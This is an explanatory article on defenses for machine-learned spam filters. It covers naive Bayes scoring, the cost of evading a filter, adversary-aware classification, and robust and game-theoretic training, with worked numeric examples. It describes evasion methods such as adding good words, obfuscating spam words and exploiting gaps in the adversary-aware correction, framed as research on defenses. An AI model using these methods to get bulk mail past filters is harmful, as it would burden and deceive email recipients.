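# Defenses designed for adversarial spam filtering: adversary-aware training, retraining, randomization and ensembles

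## How a spam filter scores a message and what evading it costs

A spam filter is a program that separates unsolicited bulk email from the mail its recipient wants. Early filters used keyword patterns that people wrote by hand and had to keep rewriting. In 1998 Sahami and colleagues trained a filter on messages that people had sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and within a few years popular programs such as SpamAssassin and SpamBayes were also learning from sorted mail. Spammers changed their messages in response. Fawcett's *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering* collects examples from the early 2000s, such as "v.ia.g.ra", words with bogus HTML comments between the letters, and adverts padded with ordinary English unrelated to the product.

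From about 2004, some machine learning researchers began designing filters for this opponent. They proposed filters that predict the spammer's next move, filters that retrain constantly, filters that spammers cannot inspect or predict, and filters that rely on so many features that a few changes no longer get a message through. How much any of these helps depends on fairly simple arithmetic about a message's score and the effort needed to change it.

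### From words to a score

The most popular learned filter of the period was naive Bayes, and it begins by counting. From a pile of sorted mail it estimates, for each word, what fraction of spam contains the word and what fraction of legitimate mail does. Given a new message, it compares the probability that the message is spam with the probability that it is legitimate, assuming that words occur independently of one another within each class. Real language doesn't work like that (hence "naive"), but the assumption lets the filter multiply word-by-word ratios, where estimating the probability of each whole message would take far more mail than anyone has. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

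log-odds of spam = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Here xᵢ records whether word i is present or absent, and the first term reflects how much of all incoming mail is spam.

Adding a word to a message replaces the word's "absent" term with its "present" term, and the word's weight is the resulting change in the sum. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of spam and 17% of legitimate mail. Its "present" term is ln(0.01/0.17), about −2.8, and its "absent" term is ln(0.99/0.83), about +0.2, so its weight is about −3. If the word occurred in only 7% of legitimate mail, its weight would be about −2, and at 2.7% it would be about −1. Words like these, which have negative weights because they are more typical of legitimate mail, are called "good words".

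Lowd and Meek point out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that naive Bayes amounts to a list of weights and a threshold. So does the maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, which sets its weights by fitting the spam and legitimate labels directly. To get past either filter, a spammer has to bring the message's total weight below the threshold.

### Two mistakes of very different price

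The score at which a filter should block a message depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed spam message briefly irritates the reader. A false positive, meaning a legitimate message that the filter blocks, may keep the reader from ever seeing something important. Fawcett relays an argument from Ken Schneider of the filtering company Brightmail that once a filter blocks even a little legitimate mail, people have to start checking their spam folder, which defeats the purpose of having the filter.

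*An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) builds this asymmetry into the decision rule. If one false positive is as bad as λ missed spams, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed λ, which means the probability of spam exceeds λ/(1+λ). A companion paper, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, 2000), bases λ on what happens to a blocked message. It suggests 999 if the filter deletes the message, 9 if the filter returns it with a request to re-send it to a private address, and 1 if the filter only flags it.

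They tried these settings on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list mixed with 481 spams. Performance was the "total cost ratio", the cost of having no filter divided by the cost of having one, so that anything below 1 means the user would be better off without:

total cost ratio = number of spams / (λ × false positives + missed spams)

At λ = 1, the best version of the filter caught 83% of spam and had a ratio of 5.66. At λ = 999, the plain version caught 74% of spam and had a ratio of 0.23. The published percentages imply that it blocked about two of 2,412 legitimate messages, but each counted as 999 errors in a collection with only 481 spams to catch. One version got above 1 at this setting by making no false positives, but only when the researchers gave it exactly 300 words to work with. The researchers concluded that the filter was not safe to use if it deleted the messages it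 blocked.

I should not make λ sound like a known quantity, though.

Fawcett observes that only the recipient knows how much harm losing a message would do, and early designers mostly guessed. One well-known filter counted the words in legitimate messages twice. The organisers of a 2003 data-mining contest capped false positives at 1% and gave no reason for the figure.

Making a filter more cautious about blocking legitimate mail also makes it easier for spammers to evade. On a log scale, raising λ from 1 to 999 raises the threshold for blocking a message by ln 999, or about 6.9. This helps a spammer more than adding two words of weight −3. Lowd and Meek saw the effect when they briefly lowered their filters' false positive rate from 10% to 5%, which made the filters easier to get past with good words.

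From here on, "score" means the log-odds minus ln λ, and the filter blocks a message when its score is above zero.

### Evasion, and what it costs

Evasion means changing a spam message so that a trained filter passes it, without touching the filter's training data. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) distinguishes evasion from attacks that plant messages in the training set. Planted messages can do a lot of damage (Barreno could make SpamBayes unusable by controlling 1% of its training mail), but they call for different defenses.

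Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the price of evasion an exact form. Start from the message the spammer would most like to send, the one with the best sales pitch. Every departure from it makes the advert a little worse, and some departures hurt more than others: removing the product's name costs more than removing most other words. If aᵢ is the price of changing word i, the cost of sending a version x in place of the ideal version x* is

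a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

The hardness of evasion is the smallest such cost among all the messages that the filter passes, and the minimum-cost disguise is the version that achieves it. If every aᵢ is 1, hardness is the number of words the spammer has to change.

The spammer's best response is the change that maximizes the value of delivery minus the cost of the change. If even the lowest-cost disguise costs more than delivery is worth, the best response is to leave the message unchanged.

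Take an advert that scores +6. The spammer can add up to six good words, with weights of −3, −2, −2, −1, −1 and −1. Each occurs in 1% of spam, each costs 1 unit to add, and a delivered message is worth 4 units. Adding the strongest words first gives:

| Words added | Score | Outcome | Spammer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | blocked | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | blocked | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | blocked | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | delivered | 4 − 3 = 1 |
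| 4 | −2 | delivered | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | delivered | −1 |
| 6 | −4 | delivered | −2 |

No pair of words is enough, since even the best pair leaves the score at +1. Three words are enough, so the hardness of evasion is 3 and the best response earns the spammer 1 unit. Some other sets of three also work, such as words with weights of −3, −2 and −1, which bring the score to exactly zero, just low enough to pass. A defense that forced the spammer to add five words would make evasion unprofitable, though still possible.

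Real filters have many more weights, but the same method can measure how hard they are to evade. Lowd and Meek trained naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages, then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.13, so getting the median spam past it takes at least eight added words. In the maximum entropy filter it was −0.63, so two might be enough. The maximum entropy filter was nevertheless more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spams at the same false positive rate.

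Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, found a similar gap between a filter's accuracy and how hard it is to evade. They trained eight linear filters on 10,000 messages from a public collection and tested them on the next 10,000. Without an attack the eight performed almost identically, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given a designer no reason to prefer one over another. The researchers then simulated a spammer who added good words and obfuscated bad ones, always starting with the largest remaining weight, which is the optimal order when all changes count equally. The filters' performance fell at very different rates, but after 30 to 50 changes per message, all the test spam got through every filter.

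### What the spammer knows and what the spammer can change

Those last results assume a spammer who knows every weight. Biggio and colleagues divide a spammer's knowledge into five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained weights and threshold, and any feedback the filter gives. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish a spammer who knows everything, one who knows nothing about the particular filter, and one who sees only its yes-or-no answers to test messages.

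Lowd and Meek tested several ways for a spammer who knows nothing about the filter to choose words to add to a message. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but disguising a typical spam took between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the word list. Words that are frequent in ordinary text but rare in public spam archives worked far better. With the right source text, adding 112 of these words got half the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 did the same for a maximum entropy filter, but the best source for one filter was the worst for the other. When the spammer could learn from test messages, the number fell to 30.

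In the small example, a spammer who knows which six words are good but not their weights does best to leave the advert unchanged, because no number of randomly chosen words turns a profit. Only 7 of the 20 possible trios get the advert through, so three random words bring in 1.4 units on average and cost 3. Five words always work, but they cost 5 and a delivery is worth only 4.

Assuming that a spammer knows everything about the filter is useful as a worst case, because a filter that withstands such a spammer also withstands one who knows less. Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume as little secrecy as they realistically can. Lowd and Meek call perfect knowledge unrealistic and object to the first game-theoretic model of spam filtering, from 2004, on that ground. They seem right about working spammers. Current work calls the full-knowledge case "white-box" and the limited-knowledge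 case "black-box". Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, regard the black-box case as usually more realistic, and use it to attack six deep-learning filters by altering characters, words and sentences.

Even a spammer who knows every weight in the filter is limited in what they can change, because an advert must keep the product's name, or some readable version of it, to sell anything. Biggio and colleagues therefore specify the attacker's powers separately from the attacker's knowledge: whether the attack reaches the training data, how many messages the attacker controls, which features the attacker can change, and by how much. In the example, the spammer can only add six particular words. Obfuscating the bad words that produced the +6 would be a further power and would need its own cost.

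### Three tests for a defense

Does a defense still help once spammers know about it? What does it cost in false positives? And what does it cost to run?

The spammer's knowledge matters because a defense can either make evasion harder or merely hide an easy disguise without making it harder to use. Suppose the filter's owner shuffles the six weights in the example among the six words. The spammer's old trio may well stop working, but anyone who learns the new weights can again get through for 3 units. Secrecy can still delay spammers, but how long depends on how well the secret is kept. Barreno doubts that training data is easy to keep secret, since it has to resemble the mail that everybody receives.

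False positives rule out the most obvious defense, blocking more messages. If the owner lowers the cut-off from 0 to −2, the advert needs four good words, evasion costs 4, and the spammer no longer profits. But the filter now also blocks every legitimate message that scores between −2 and 0. More sophisticated defenses have the same problem to a lesser degree. Barreno expects that making a learning algorithm more robust against the worst attacks will often make it less effective on average.

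Running a spam filter takes computing time and people to label new mail and maintain the system. Spammers can sometimes increase this workload deliberately. Barreno gives the example of filters that analyse images to catch adverts hidden in pictures, which takes much longer than analysing text. An attacker could send such a filter many emails with images attached, and the extra processing would delay everyone's mail or even stop some of it from arriving.

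## Filters that compute the spammer's best response

A spammer's best response depends on the filter's weights and on what each change costs, and the filter's owner can calculate it as well as the spammer can. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a filter built on this idea. For each incoming message, the filter computes which spam messages a spammer would have disguised as exactly that message, and adds up their probabilities before classifying it. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the start of adversarial machine learning to this paper.

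At the time, people usually rebuilt the filter by hand when spammers found a new trick. Algorithms already existed for concept drift, which is change over time in what spam and legitimate mail look like, but Dalvi and colleagues argued that these would not solve the problem. These algorithms don't account for the mail changing in response to the filter.

### Two players and their payoffs

The model is a game between the filter's owner, who picks a rule C for sorting messages, and the spammer, who picks a rule A for altering them. Legitimate senders alter nothing, so A(x) = x for all their messages. Each player tries to maximize an average payoff over all mail:

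owner's payoff = Σ P(x, y) [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]

spammer's payoff = Σ P(x, y) [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here y is the true class of message x, and C(A(x)) is the verdict on the altered version. U_C is what that verdict is worth to the owner, positive for correct verdicts and negative for mistakes. Vᵢ is the cost of measuring feature i. It matters in fields like counter-terrorism, where gathering one more fact can take staff and expensive equipment. Counting the words in an email costs almost nothing, and the spam experiments leave Vᵢ out. U_A is what the verdict is worth to the spammer, and W is the total cost of the spammer's changes.

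The textbook solution would be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. With realistic costs, finding one is generally infeasible. A filter that checks for just ten words can receive 2^10 = 1,024 different messages, which can be sorted into spam and legitimate mail in 2^1,024 ways. Playing an equilibrium strategy also means assuming that the opponent plays perfectly, which the researchers thought highly unrealistic.

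So they let the players take turns. The owner trains naive Bayes assuming nobody is tampering with the mail, the spammer finds the best way past that filter, and the owner then finds the best filter against that spammer. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this scheme "forward myopic", since each player responds to the other's last move without looking further ahead.

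### Finding the cheapest disguise

On the spammer's turn, the task is to find the minimum-cost disguise. Dalvi and colleagues write this as an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Let δᵢ be 1 if the spammer changes feature i and 0 if not, let cᵢ be the price of that change, and let gᵢ be how far it lowers the score:

minimize Σ cᵢδᵢ subject to Σ gᵢδᵢ ≥ the message's score

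In the running example the advert scores +6 and each of the six good words costs 1 unit. The constraint is 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄ + δ₅ + δ₆ ≥ 6, and the cheapest solution uses three words. (If a feature can take more than two values, as when a word has several synonyms, each replacement gets its own δ and the spammer may choose at most one.)

When all changes cost the same, the spammer can simply add the strongest words first. With unequal prices this shortcut can fail, and the problem becomes at least as hard as the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The researchers get around this by rounding the weights to whole steps and solving smaller versions of the problem first. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w using only the first i words. The best solution either leaves out word i, or pays for it and has only w − gᵢ left to find:

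F(i, w) = min{F(i − 1, w), cᵢ + F(i − 1, w − gᵢ)}

F is 0 once w is zero or less, and infinite if the score still has to fall and no words remain. For the example this gives:

| Words available | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| −3, −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | ∞ |
| −3, −2, −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| all six | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

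The entry at the bottom right is the cost of disguising the advert. Computing time grows with the number of words times the number of steps the score has to fall, which is manageable for ordinary messages.

The filter doesn't need to fill in a table for messages that are very obviously spam. In the example, each unit of cost lowers the score by at most 3 and a delivery is worth 4 units, so disguising an advert that scores above 12 is never worthwhile.

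### Counting the possible originals

The owner moves next. The spammer's alterations leave legitimate mail as it was, and they don't change what share of the mail is spam. Only one quantity in the naive Bayes calculation needs correcting, the probability that a spam message arrives looking like x′. The corrected version is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The sum covers every original whose cheapest disguise is x′, provided the disguise is worth its cost. It also includes x′ itself if the spammer would send x′ unaltered, either because plain naive Bayes already passes it or because disguising it would cost too much. After that the filter applies the ordinary decision rule, and blocks x′ when

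P(spam) P_A(x′ | spam) / [P(legitimate) P(x′ | legitimate)] > λ

where λ is the harm of a false positive relative to that of a missed spam.

Suppose λ = 1 and the advert arrives with its three strongest good words added. Its score is −1, so plain naive Bayes puts the odds of spam at e^−1, about 0.37, and passes it. The adversary-aware filter also accounts for what the message may have looked like before. Each of the three words may have been added or may have been there already, so there are eight possible originals. Seven of them would have needed a disguise, and for each of the seven, this message is the disguise that adds the fewest words. (This assumes that the spammer breaks ties by adding the strongest words first, as in the researchers' own word-adding experiment.) Since each word occurs in 1% of spam, a spam without the word is 99 times as common as the same spam with it. Summing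 over the eight originals therefore multiplies the odds by (1 + 99)^3 = 1,000,000, which raises them to about 370,000, and the filter blocks the message.

That factor of 100 per word exactly cancels the 1%. The filter now treats each word as if every disguised advert of this kind contained it, while only 17% of legitimate mail contains the strongest of the three and 7% contains each of the others. The good words are therefore now evidence of spam, and the message scores higher than the bare advert did.

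A real message contains many more words, so checking every possible original would take far too long. One of the paper's theorems shortens the search. If x′ is the easiest disguise for some message, it is also the easiest for any message partway between that one and x′, because a spammer starting from the original could also have used any easier way to finish. The filter can therefore take words out one at a time and check whether x′ is the easiest disguise for what remains. A word that fails this check cannot be part of any larger disguise that ends in x′.

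Adding up only these one-word changes gives a lower limit for the sum. In the example, the limit is 1 + 3 × 99 = 298 instead of 1,000,000. That still brings the odds to about 110, so the filter blocks the message. Dalvi and colleagues used the lower limit in their experiments and found that it worked well.

### Too many good words, or none

The correction only covers messages that a cost-minimizing spammer would produce. Suppose the spammer adds all six good words, which brings the score to −4. Removing even the strongest one leaves a score of −1 or lower, so plain naive Bayes would have passed the message without it. A cost-minimizing spammer adds no unnecessary words, so a changed word can belong to a minimum-cost disguise only if undoing that change would get the message blocked again (the paper's Lemma 5.1). None of the six words meets this condition, so the sum shrinks to a single term,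 the message itself, and the filter passes it at odds of e^−4, about 0.02.

The filter thus blocks the advert with three good words and passes it with six. The strongest five would also be enough, but the spammer cannot profit either way, because six words cost 6 units, five cost 5, and a delivery is worth only 4. If a delivery were worth 20 units, as in the researchers' experiments, five words would leave a profit of 15. Attackers have other reasons to change a message more than necessary. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) notes that only just crossing the boundary is strictly enough, but recommends continuing until the classifier gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

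A spammer can also get past the adversary-aware filter by sending the advert undisguised. Plain naive Bayes blocks the bare advert, which scores +6, but a delivery earns the spammer 4 units and a disguise uses up only 3. According to the model, the spammer would therefore never send the advert bare. Its own term drops out of the sum and no other original message adds one, so P_A is zero and the adversary-aware filter passes it. A spammer who found this out could stop using disguises and keep all 4 units.

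An owner could close the gap by running both filters and blocking whatever either one blocks. The spammer would then need at least four words, such as those with weights −2, −2, −1 and −1. These bring the score to exactly zero, and they escape the correction because the modelled spammer would have used the −3 word. Adding them costs 4 units, which leaves the spammer no profit. Unfortunately, the adversary-aware filter gets its low false positive rate from the same gap for undisguised messages.

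### Results on Ling-Spam

The main experiment used Ling-Spam, the same 2,412 legitimate mailing-list messages and 481 spams that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had worked with. Dalvi and colleagues split it into ten parts and tested on each in turn after training on the other nine. The owner gained 1 point for a correct verdict, lost 1 for a missed spam, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for a false positive. These three false-positive penalties correspond to λ of 5.5, 50.5 and 500.5.

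The simulated spammer earned 20 units for each delivered message and could disguise a message in three ways. It could add words at 1 unit each, which allowed up to 20 words, add words at 0.1 units per character, which allowed up to 200 characters, or swap words for synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, at 1 unit per swap. The synonym version used a different form of naive Bayes that counts how often each word occurs.

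| Attack and filter | Missed spam, penalty 10 | Missed spam, penalty 100 | Missed spam, penalty 1,000 | False positives at the three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, naive Bayes | 94 | 124 | 165 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Added words, naive Bayes | 481 | 481 | 481 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Added words, adversary-aware | 93 | 123 | 164 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Added characters, naive Bayes | 477 | 477 | 477 | 2, 1, 1 |
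| Added characters, adversary-aware | 94 | 124 | 165 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Synonyms, naive Bayes | 408 | 413 | 414 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Synonyms, adversary-aware | 164 | 196 | 229 | 1, 0, 0 |

With a penalty of 10, naive Bayes went from missing 94 spams to missing all of them when the spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 under the same attack, about as many as naive Bayes had missed without it. Synonyms were harder to counter, but the adversary-aware filter still cut the misses from 408 to 164.

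These are best-case numbers because the simulated spammer exactly matched the one in the filter's calculation. It had the same penalty for each change, the same limit on total penalties and the same rule for choosing changes, and it never changed a message more than necessary.

The adversary-aware filter's results look even better for false positives than for missed spam. It blocked one legitimate message in one of the nine conditions and none in the others. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send a spam unaltered, so the filter lets through many legitimate messages that naive Bayes would have blocked. However, the number of messages involved is tiny. At a penalty of 1,000, the counts in the table imply an average score of 0.54 points per message for naive Bayes on untouched mail and 0.89 for the adversary-aware filter on mail with added words, and a single legitimate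 message accounts for nearly all of that difference.

The same explanation implies a serious failure that the experiments did not test for. Adding words got every spam in the collection past naive Bayes, so each of the 387 spams that naive Bayes had blocked at a penalty of 10 had a disguise within the spammer's limits. According to its equations, the adversary-aware filter would have passed all 387 if the spammer had sent them unaltered.

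A second collection contained 642 legitimate messages, all about conferences or jobs, and 789 spams. Spam made up a larger share of this mail, so attacks did more damage, and the average score for naive Bayes fell below zero. The researchers also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on this second collection, to imitate ordinary drift in the mail. Both did only marginally worse than when trained on the second collection itself.

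The filter took under 5 milliseconds per email in every scenario, while the simulated spammer took around 500 milliseconds to plan the attack when it was charged for characters.

### Playing more than one round

The method for finding the lowest-cost disguises works only against naive Bayes, so the spammer can't apply it directly to the owner's new adversary-aware filter. Dalvi and colleagues therefore had the spammer train a fresh naive Bayes filter at the end of each round, using that round's messages labeled with the adversary-aware filter's verdicts. The spammer plans the next attack against this copy, and the owner builds the next adversary-aware filter on it. The copies performed almost as well as the filters they imitated, which the researchers took as justification for using them.

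They played this game on Ling-Spam with added words. The adversary-aware filter beat naive Bayes in every round, and its margin was widest at a penalty of 1,000. But the players never reached an equilibrium, and the owner's payoff kept alternating between two values.

This happens because good words go in and out of use. In one round, the spammer adds the best ones to many spams. Those words become common in spam, so the copy trained on that round's mail no longer gives them strongly negative weights, and the spammer switches to others. The next round's spam lacks the original words, so the next copy gives them strongly negative weights again, and the spammer goes back to them.

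Each copy learns only from the latest round, which probably makes the swings larger than they would be for a filter that kept older mail. The game also leaves open the most worrying question, whether a spammer could exploit the correction itself by adding surplus words or adding none. Its spammer never tries this because it treats every filter as naive Bayes.

### How far the assumptions hold

The calculation requires each player to know all of the other's prices, payoffs and probabilities. Lowd and Meek objected that real spammers lack this knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues had already conceded this, but argued that each side can usually make a rough guess. They left the design of a filter that tolerates bad guesses to future work.

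In the running example, a rough guess of a delivery's value still helps somewhat. Suppose the owner believes a delivery is worth 2 units when it is really worth 4. The filter still blocks the advert with the three strongest words, since originals lacking one of them are enough to push the odds to about 110. It also blocks the bare advert again, because at that value the model's spammer would not disguise it. But it now passes the advert with only the −3 word and one −2 word, because that version scores +1 and the model's spammer would have added one more word. The real spammer uses 2 units to get through and keeps 2.

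Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, used real mail to test the effect of wrong guesses. They had 4,601 emails, each described by which of 54 words it contained, and a spammer who could add one word. One of their filters followed the game-theoretic approach and assumed a single value for the spammer's beliefs. The other, ACRA, assigns probability distributions to the spammer's payoffs, costs and beliefs. It simulates the spammer's decision 1,000 times with different draws from these distributions and counts how often each original turns into x′. That frequency is the original's weight in the sum, whereas the calculation by Dalvi and colleagues either counts an original fully or leaves it out.

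They then varied the spammer's own estimate of the chance that the filter will catch a given disguise, which they considered the hardest thing to guess. When this estimate was close to the assumed value, the game-theoretic filter and ACRA performed about equally well, except that ACRA did worse if the owner had allowed for too much uncertainty. When the estimate was further off, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy, while ACRA's accuracy stayed above 87% even when the errors followed a different distribution from the one it assumed.

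Assuming exact knowledge lowers accuracy when the assumption is wrong, but a filter's owner can do without it. ACRA is still some way from practical use, though. On Ling-Spam with two added words, a faster version missed 5.7% of spam, while naive Bayes missed all of it. That version also blocked 3.9% of legitimate mail. ACRA also has to simulate the spammer's decision for every incoming message. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) moves this simulation to the training phase for large problems.

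In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) used a different kind of classifier and found that preparing for strong attacks can be overly pessimistic when the real attacks are mild.

A spammer who knows less than the model assumes may do better against the adversary-aware filter, because the filter is built around a single predicted response. A spammer who cannot see the weights has good reason to add more words than necessary, and the surplus switches off the correction. The filter may therefore do better against an expert who adds exactly three words than against an amateur who adds a whole paragraph. Knowing less could only hurt the spammer if the filter withstood everything a fully informed spammer could do.

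The model also assumes that the spammer believes the filter is plain naive Bayes. That seems reasonable for the first few days, but a spammer who sends out a bare advert and sees it delivered has learned that the filter has changed. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that the next step is to find the best attack on the adversary-aware filter, then the best filter against that attack, and so on indefinitely. They call it a key open question how far anyone can do this analytically.

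The researchers also assume that nobody has tampered with the training mail. But spam archives are full of messages that spammers had already disguised, for instance with the random dictionary words that Lowd and Meek noticed. The word frequencies a filter learns from such an archive already partly reflect these disguises, and the correction then counts them a second time. The assumption fails in the repeated game too, because from the second round on the filter learns from mail that the spammer has altered. Deliberate tampering would be worse still. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) made SpamBayes unusable with control of only 1% of the training mail.

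The last premise is that costs add up, so adding two words costs as much as adding one and then the other. The shortcut for finding possible originals depends on this. Dalvi and colleagues defend only a weaker condition, that a direct change never costs more than the same change made in two steps. They say it holds in most real domains because the spammer can always make the change in two steps instead. That sounds right, but it doesn't establish that each extra word costs as much as the last. When a spammer pads an advert with a page of ordinary English, as in Fawcett's examples, adding 200 words costs about the same as adding 20, so the spammer has no reason to stop once the message is just good enough to pass.

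The researchers wrote that an adversary-aware filter will always need regular human intervention because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable. One of their proposals was to let people add new features to the filter in each round. They postponed the cases of several spammers at once and of spammers who play badly.

### Best responses for other classifiers

Naive Bayes was a convenient place to start because its score is a plain sum, which makes the table of cheapest disguises possible. Dalvi and colleagues hoped to extend the method to decision trees, support vector machines and other classifiers. Researchers now study the general problem as "strategic classification", in which people alter their own data to get a favourable decision. The most common approach, according to *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026), is to choose the classifier that makes the fewest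 errors after everyone has given their best response. The response therefore affects the classifier's weights during training, whereas the 2004 filter keeps its naive Bayes weights and corrects for the response when a message arrives.

Computing the spammer's best response is still the difficult part. In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) call the inability to compute it a central limitation for classifiers whose score is not a simple weighted sum, and they propose a new way to do so.

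Ties are also a problem, because a spammer with two equally good disguises may not choose the one the owner expected. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) trains a spam classifier assuming the spammer always picks the tied response that is worst for the classifier. If the owner in the running example ran both filters and counted every tied disguise in the sum, the four-word disguise would no longer get through, and the spammer would need five words.

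## Training on simulated attacks, worst cases and equilibria

Instead of correcting for the spammer each time a message arrives, a filter's owner can put the spammer into the training, so that the weights themselves come out differently. Ordinary training picks the weights w that give the lowest loss on a pile of sorted mail. Training against an opponent picks the weights that give the lowest loss after an imagined spammer has altered the spam in that pile:

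Σ loss(w, x) over legitimate mail + Σ loss(w, A(x)) over spam + a penalty on large weights

A(x) is the altered version of message x. It usually depends on the weights w, because spammers alter a message differently to evade different weights, and this dependence makes the sum hard to minimize.

The methods differ mainly in who or what alters the spam. Worst-case training assumes an opponent who does as much damage to the filter as a fixed limit allows. Game models give the spammer costs and aims that are not simply the opposite of the filter's. Retraining on simulated attacks leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and trains it on spam that a program has disguised.

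### Losing the most useful words

A word can be a strong sign of spam in the training mail and disappear a few months later. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, give the example of "hurricane". They wanted a filter that would still work after an opponent deleted any K features from each message.

They started from the support vector machine (SVM), a linear filter that tries to keep spam and legitimate mail on opposite sides of zero with some room to spare. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A message then costs the filter [1 − y × score]₊, where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. There is no loss if the score is on the correct side by at least 1. The robust version charges for the score after the most harmful deletion:

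minimize over w: ½‖w‖² + C Σ max [1 − y × (score after deleting K features)]₊

The maximum is over all ways of deleting K features from that message, and C sets how much the losses matter relative to the penalty on large weights. The worst deletion is easy to find because it removes the K features that contribute most to the correct verdict, which are the strongest signs of spam in a spam message and the strongest good words in a legitimate one.

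Suppose K = 1 and the advert from the running example gets its +6 from a single word. The worst deletion leaves a score of 0 and a loss of 1. If three words contributed 2 points each, the worst deletion would leave +4 and no loss, so the training favours weights spread across several words.

Globerson and Roweis turned the problem into a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly. It is much larger than the ordinary SVM problem, with roughly one variable for each message-feature pair, and they considered it feasible for about a thousand messages and a thousand features. They also considered an opponent who must delete the same K features from every message. This assumption is less pessimistic and seems closer to what happens when a topic goes out of fashion. But they could solve this version only by trying every possible set of K features, which is impractical once K reaches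 about ten.

Their spam experiments were small, with each filter learning from only 50 messages. One collection had 4,601 emails and 57 features, and the other had 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox and 185 features. On the first collection, the robust filter made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even when nothing had been deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the mail was changing anyway or that the SVM had overfitted its 50 messages. On the mailbox collection, the robust filter did better for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both filters did about as well as always guessing the more common class.

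The tests used random feature deletion rather than attacks by real spammers. The researchers chose K using 200 messages that had undergone the same deletions as the test mail. In practice, the filter's owner would have to guess how heavy the attack would be.

Deletion also covers disguised words, because a filter that has learned the word "viagra" and receives "v.ia.g.ra" has in effect lost a feature. It does not cover padding a message with good words, which adds features. *Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) generalized the approach to other kinds of alteration and other loss functions.

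### Giving the spammer costs

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, object that assuming a worst-case opponent usually makes the attacker too hostile. A fraudster who sends spam wants to make money, and an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false positives. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites, because the fraudster gains nothing by making the filter lose legitimate mail.

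They therefore wrote down a separate cost for each side. If every message counts equally, and x′ is the altered version of x, the costs are

filter's cost = average loss(score of x′, true class) + (ρ_f / 2) ‖w‖²

senders' cost = average loss(score of x′, "legitimate") + (ρ_s / 2) × average ‖x′ − x‖²

All senders, including legitimate ones, count as one player. They all want a low score, and ρ_s sets the penalty for altering a message to get one.

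In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. Brückner and Scheffer let the filter move first. Its owner looks for the weights with the lowest loss after the senders respond, and assumes that senders with several equally good responses will choose the one worst for the filter. The 2026 work on pessimistic bilevel optimization treats ties the same way. Such two-level problems are NP-hard even when every formula is linear. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs manageable by letting senders change features by any amount, including fractions.

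The simplest version penalizes senders in proportion to the score. Their best response is to change each feature by −wᵢ/ρ_s, which lowers the score by the sum of the squared weights divided by ρ_s. In the running example, the squared weights of the six good words add up to 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20. If ρ_s is 10 and nothing else can change, the spammer adds 0.3 of the strongest word, 0.2 of each word with weight −2 and 0.1 of each word with weight −1. This lowers the score by 2, although a real message can't contain a fraction of a word.

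Training against this response amounts to training an SVM with shifted margins. If κ is the expected reduction, spam has to score at least 1 + κ to avoid a loss, while legitimate mail only has to score below −1 + κ. The shift makes sense for spam, but for legitimate mail it looks dangerous to me when κ is large. With κ = 2, a legitimate message that scores +0.5 incurs no loss in training, because in the model its sender also lowers the score. A real sender won't do this, so the filter will block the message.

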